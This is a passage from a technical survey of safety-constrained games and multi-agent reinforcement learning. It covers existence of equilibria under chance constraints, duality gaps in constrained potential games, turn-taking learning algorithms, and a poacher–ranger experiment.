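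Their strategies are also more general than action distributions. Each is a list of complex numbers whose real parts form an ordinary probability distribution and whose imaginary parts sum to zero. They use these strategies to model a transmitter and a jammer that choose waveforms. The model limits the norm of each list because otherwise the imaginary parts could grow without bound and the minimax theorem would not apply.

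When the distribution of the data is unknown, players can enforce the constraint for every scenario in a sample. Paccagnan and Campi (2019), in *The scenario approach meets uncertain variational inequalities and game theory*, extend this method from optimisation to games. If each scenario gives a convex set, the intersection of these sets is also convex, and the usual existence proof applies as long as the intersection is not empty. They also bound the probability that a new scenario will make the equilibrium unsafe. The bound depends on the number of sampled scenarios whose removal would change the equilibrium. With convex constraints, this number is again at most the number of decision variables. Their theorem assumes that the equilibrium is unique. The method fails for the patrol robot because no p is both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6, so the intersection is empty.

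### When two players share a limit

Suppose two robots approach a narrow junction, enter with probabilities p and q, and collide if both enter. The chance of harm is pq, and the operator requires pq ≤ 0.05. With either probability fixed, this limit is linear in the other, so each robot's options always form a convex set. But the limit is bilinear in the pair, and the safe pairs form the same non-convex set as for the fragile brakes, so Rosen's theorem does not apply.

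If each robot earns 1 for entering, equilibria still exist. Every pair with pq = 0.05 is one, because neither robot can enter more often without breaking the limit. But the earnings differ greatly from one equilibrium to another. At (1, 0.05) the robots earn 1.05 in total, almost all of it going to one robot. If they enter equally often, each earns only 0.224.

A traffic light would help both robots. It could send only the first through in 47.5% of cases, only the second in 47.5%, and both in 5%. Each robot would then earn 0.525 with the same chance of a collision. The two robots need a signal that both can see because they choose separately, whereas the single robot with fragile brakes could use a private coin because it made both choices itself.

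Applying the same penalty per unit of harm to both robots narrows the choice of equilibria. In *Mixed Strategy Constraints in Continuous Games*, Krusniak and Laine (2024) describe such equilibria as "fair" in a sense, but note that there can be several. At the junction, three remain: the equal pair and the two most unequal ones, (1, 0.05) and (0.05, 1).

### Keeping a strictly safe option

An equilibrium may not exist even when every decision-maker always has a permitted policy. Suppose a robot works in an aisle with probability p and earns 1 for working. An inspector visits the aisle with probability q, gaining 1/2 if the robot is there and losing 1/2 if not. The robot must keep the probability that both are in the aisle, pq, at or below δ. The inspector has no such limit.

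If δ = 0, the robot can always stay away, so its permitted set is never empty. The set is also always convex, but there is no equilibrium. If the inspector never visits, the robot always works, so the inspector wants to visit. If the inspector visits with any positive probability, the robot must stay away, so the inspector does better by not visiting.

If δ = 0.05, an equilibrium exists at p = 1/2 and q = 0.1. Staying away now keeps the risk strictly below the limit, which prevents the robot's options from vanishing abruptly. If a policy just meets the limit, mixing in a little of a strictly safe policy makes the mixture strictly safe, so the mixture remains permitted when the inspector's policy changes slightly. With δ = 0, working all the time was permitted at q = 0 but not at any positive q.

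Krusniak and Laine prove an existence theorem of this kind for games with finitely many actions, in which each limit is linear in the player's own action distribution. An equilibrium exists if, whatever the opponents do, each player has a safe distribution with an open set of safe distributions around it. *On the Equilibrium of a Class of Leader-Follower Games* (2024) uses a similar condition when a leader's decision changes the followers' chance constraints. Each follower can satisfy the limit with strict inequality by setting every quantity to zero. Action probabilities must sum to 1 and so cannot all be zero, but a player can satisfy the limit with strict inequality by putting all the probability on an action that is always harmless.

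For games with many steps, the corresponding Slater condition requires that, for each policy the opponent might use, a player has a reply that stays strictly within their own limit. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2021) uses this condition to prove that an equilibrium exists in policies that depend only on the current state. No player can gain by switching to a policy with memory. The paper also describes an earlier proof for finite games that uses occupancy measures. Once the other players' policies are fixed, each player's problem is linear in these measures.

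Their own theorem allows infinitely many states but assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are sums of separate contributions from each player. Harm at the junction is a product, so this theorem does not cover it.

### Existence on a curved safe set

Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium exists under shared limits, even if the safe combinations of policies don't form a convex set and a player sometimes has no permitted reply. Each player's payoff and safety margin must be concave in that player's own policy, which makes the player's permitted policies a convex set. Whenever some limits are met exactly, each player must also be able to change their policy in a direction that creates slack in all of those limits at once. At the junction, each robot can do this by entering less often. The patrol robot's limit fails the concavity condition because the robot's permitted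 policies have a gap.

In one of the paper's examples, two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2) must lie between two small positive bounds. The safe set consists of two separate curved pieces. If either player chooses 1/2, the product is 0, so the other has no safe reply. Neither Debreu's theorem nor Rosen's applies, but the new theorem does. If the product only has to be at least 0, the two pieces become squares that touch at (1/2, 1/2). At that point, neither player can create slack alone, so the new theorem does not apply, though an equilibrium may still exist.

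The proof treats each connected piece of the safe set separately. It shows that each piece is contractible, meaning that it can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself. Because each player's options are convex, the proof can do this by moving the players' policies, one player at a time, towards the centre of their permitted ranges. It then uses a fixed-point theorem for contractible sets in place of Kakutani's.

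The players must also respond in turn. If both robots start at 0.05 and respond simultaneously, each switches to entering every time, which would be safe if the other stayed at 0.05, and they are then certain to collide. If one responds first, the other must stay at 0.05. The proof combines such turns into a single continuous map whose fixed points are equilibria.

### Why a price can fail for a team

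In a potential game, when one player changes policy alone, that player's payoff and a shared function called the potential change by the same amount. The simplest case is a team with a common reward. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, by Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, shows that any safe combination of policies with the highest potential is an equilibrium, since a player who could safely gain by changing policy alone would raise the potential further. In a finite game, the safe set is closed and bounded and the potential is continuous, so such a combination exists whenever the safe set is non-empty, even if it is not convex.

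Finding that maximum is harder. For a single agent with an expected-cost limit, pricing the harm leaves no duality gap, but Alatur and colleagues show that a team can have one. Let two agents choose action 2 with probabilities p and q, and let harm occur only if both choose it, with a limit of pq ≤ 1/2. Their common reward is 3 if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2, and 2 otherwise. On average this is

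3 − p − q + 3pq.

The best safe pair is p = q = √(1/2), which has a reward of about 3.09. With a penalty weight λ on harm, the penalised reward is highest at (0, 0), where it is 3 + λ/2, or at (1, 1), where it is 4 − λ/2. The tightest bound is therefore 3.5, at λ = 1, and the gap is about 0.41.

A coin that both agents can see would close the gap. If they both choose action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails, they earn 3.5 and do harm exactly half the time. Agents who randomise separately cannot do this, and earn only 2.75 if each tosses a private coin.

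In a second game, the reward is 4 if both agents choose action 2 and 3 otherwise, so the average reward is 3 + pq. The best safe reward is now 3.5, and there is no duality gap. But at the best penalty weight, λ = 1, the penalty cancels the gain from pq, so every pair has a penalised reward of 3.5. Maximising the penalised reward could return any of the following pairs.

| p, q | Reward | Chance of harm | Safe? | Equilibrium? |
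|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 3.25 | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| 1, 1/2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | No | No |

The pair (1/2, 1/2) is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise the reward to 3.5 by always choosing action 2, which would just meet the limit. A zero duality gap therefore guarantees the right value but not a safe or stable pair of policies.

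### Taking turns

Alatur and colleagues' method starts from a safe combination of policies. In each round, every agent computes a nearly best safe response to the others' fixed policies by solving an ordinary constrained Markov decision process. Only the agent with the largest gain changes its policy. The method stops when no agent finds a gain above ε/2.

Every change keeps the team safe and raises the potential by more than ε/2. With n agents, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the potential can rise by at most nH in total. The method therefore ends within 2nH/ε rounds, at a combination where no agent can gain more than ε by a safe change. For two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1, the limit is 240 rounds.

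This equilibrium need not be the best one. In the game with the gap, a team that starts at (0, 0) stays there and earns 3, because either agent would lose by changing alone. The method also needs a safe starting point. With a single limit, the agents can find one by jointly minimising the expected cost. This problem has a deterministic solution, which they can carry out separately. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that finding a safe combination is NP-hard in general, even if each player's options are convex.

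In a simulated 4 × 4 grid, two agents had to reach a target while keeping their expected number of collisions at or below 0.1. Taking turns led to policies under which the agents collided in 10% of runs. Under one solution of the penalized problem, they collided in every run.

If the agents must learn the transition probabilities, the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ζ², where ζ is the smallest safety margin that any agent can secure whatever the others do. In the matrix games ζ is 0.5, while at the junction it is 0.05, so the factor is 100 times as large there. To stay safe while learning, each agent must also have access to a strictly safe reply on each of its turns.

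Later methods let agents learn at the same time. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) gives an algorithm in which each agent sees only the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost. Each update adds a penalty for moving far from the current policies to both the objective and the constraint, which turns a non-convex problem into a series of convex ones. Under technical conditions on the constraints, the agents reach an approximate equilibrium with a number of samples polynomial in the size of the problem. The theory requires all agents to have the same cost function.

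Jordan and Kamgarpour instead add a logarithm of the remaining slack to each player's objective. This term falls towards minus infinity as the slack approaches zero, so the players stay safe throughout if their steps are small enough. In potential games that meet their concavity conditions, the bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by eight. The guarantee assumes exact gradients and a safe start, and it does not cover how good the equilibrium is.

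*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) requires a team to be safe in every state it visits. The agents first look for the states from which they can stay safe forever, then improve the reward using only actions that keep the team in those states. In a finite system with predictable transitions, the agents reach an equilibrium by updating one at a time. The search for safe states also changes one agent's policy at a time, so it can miss states that become safe only if two agents change their policies together.

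### Choosing places as well as probabilities

Krusniak and Laine let each player choose a few positions in physical space and the probability of using each, and require that the realised positions be safe with a given probability. Their theorem on the existence of equilibria applies only when the positions are fixed. If players can also move them, the problem is generally non-convex, and the solver searches for points that satisfy first-order conditions, which may not be equilibria.

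In their test game, a poacher chases a hog and must stay at least one unit away from a ranger, who chases the poacher. They compared chance constraints with a requirement that the expected squared distance be at least 1. The poacher can meet that requirement by standing at the ranger's position 80% of the time and at a squared distance of 5 otherwise, which averages 1. In the experiments, solutions under the expected-distance requirement kept the required distance only 21% of the time on average.

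When the chance constraints required a 50% probability of meeting the safety limit, the average probability achieved was 44%. Requirements of 80% and 99% both gave 100%. The shortfall at 50% comes partly from the solver, which replaces the yes-or-no safety test with a smooth curve and can leave a position just inside the forbidden distance. Stricter requirements were also harder to solve, and the solver found a solution from 91% of starting points at the 50% requirement but only 73% at the 99% requirement.

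When Krusniak and Laine gave the poacher a third position, in some solutions that position was directly on the ranger, and the poacher used it as often as the limit allowed. The poacher divided the remaining probability equally between the other two positions.
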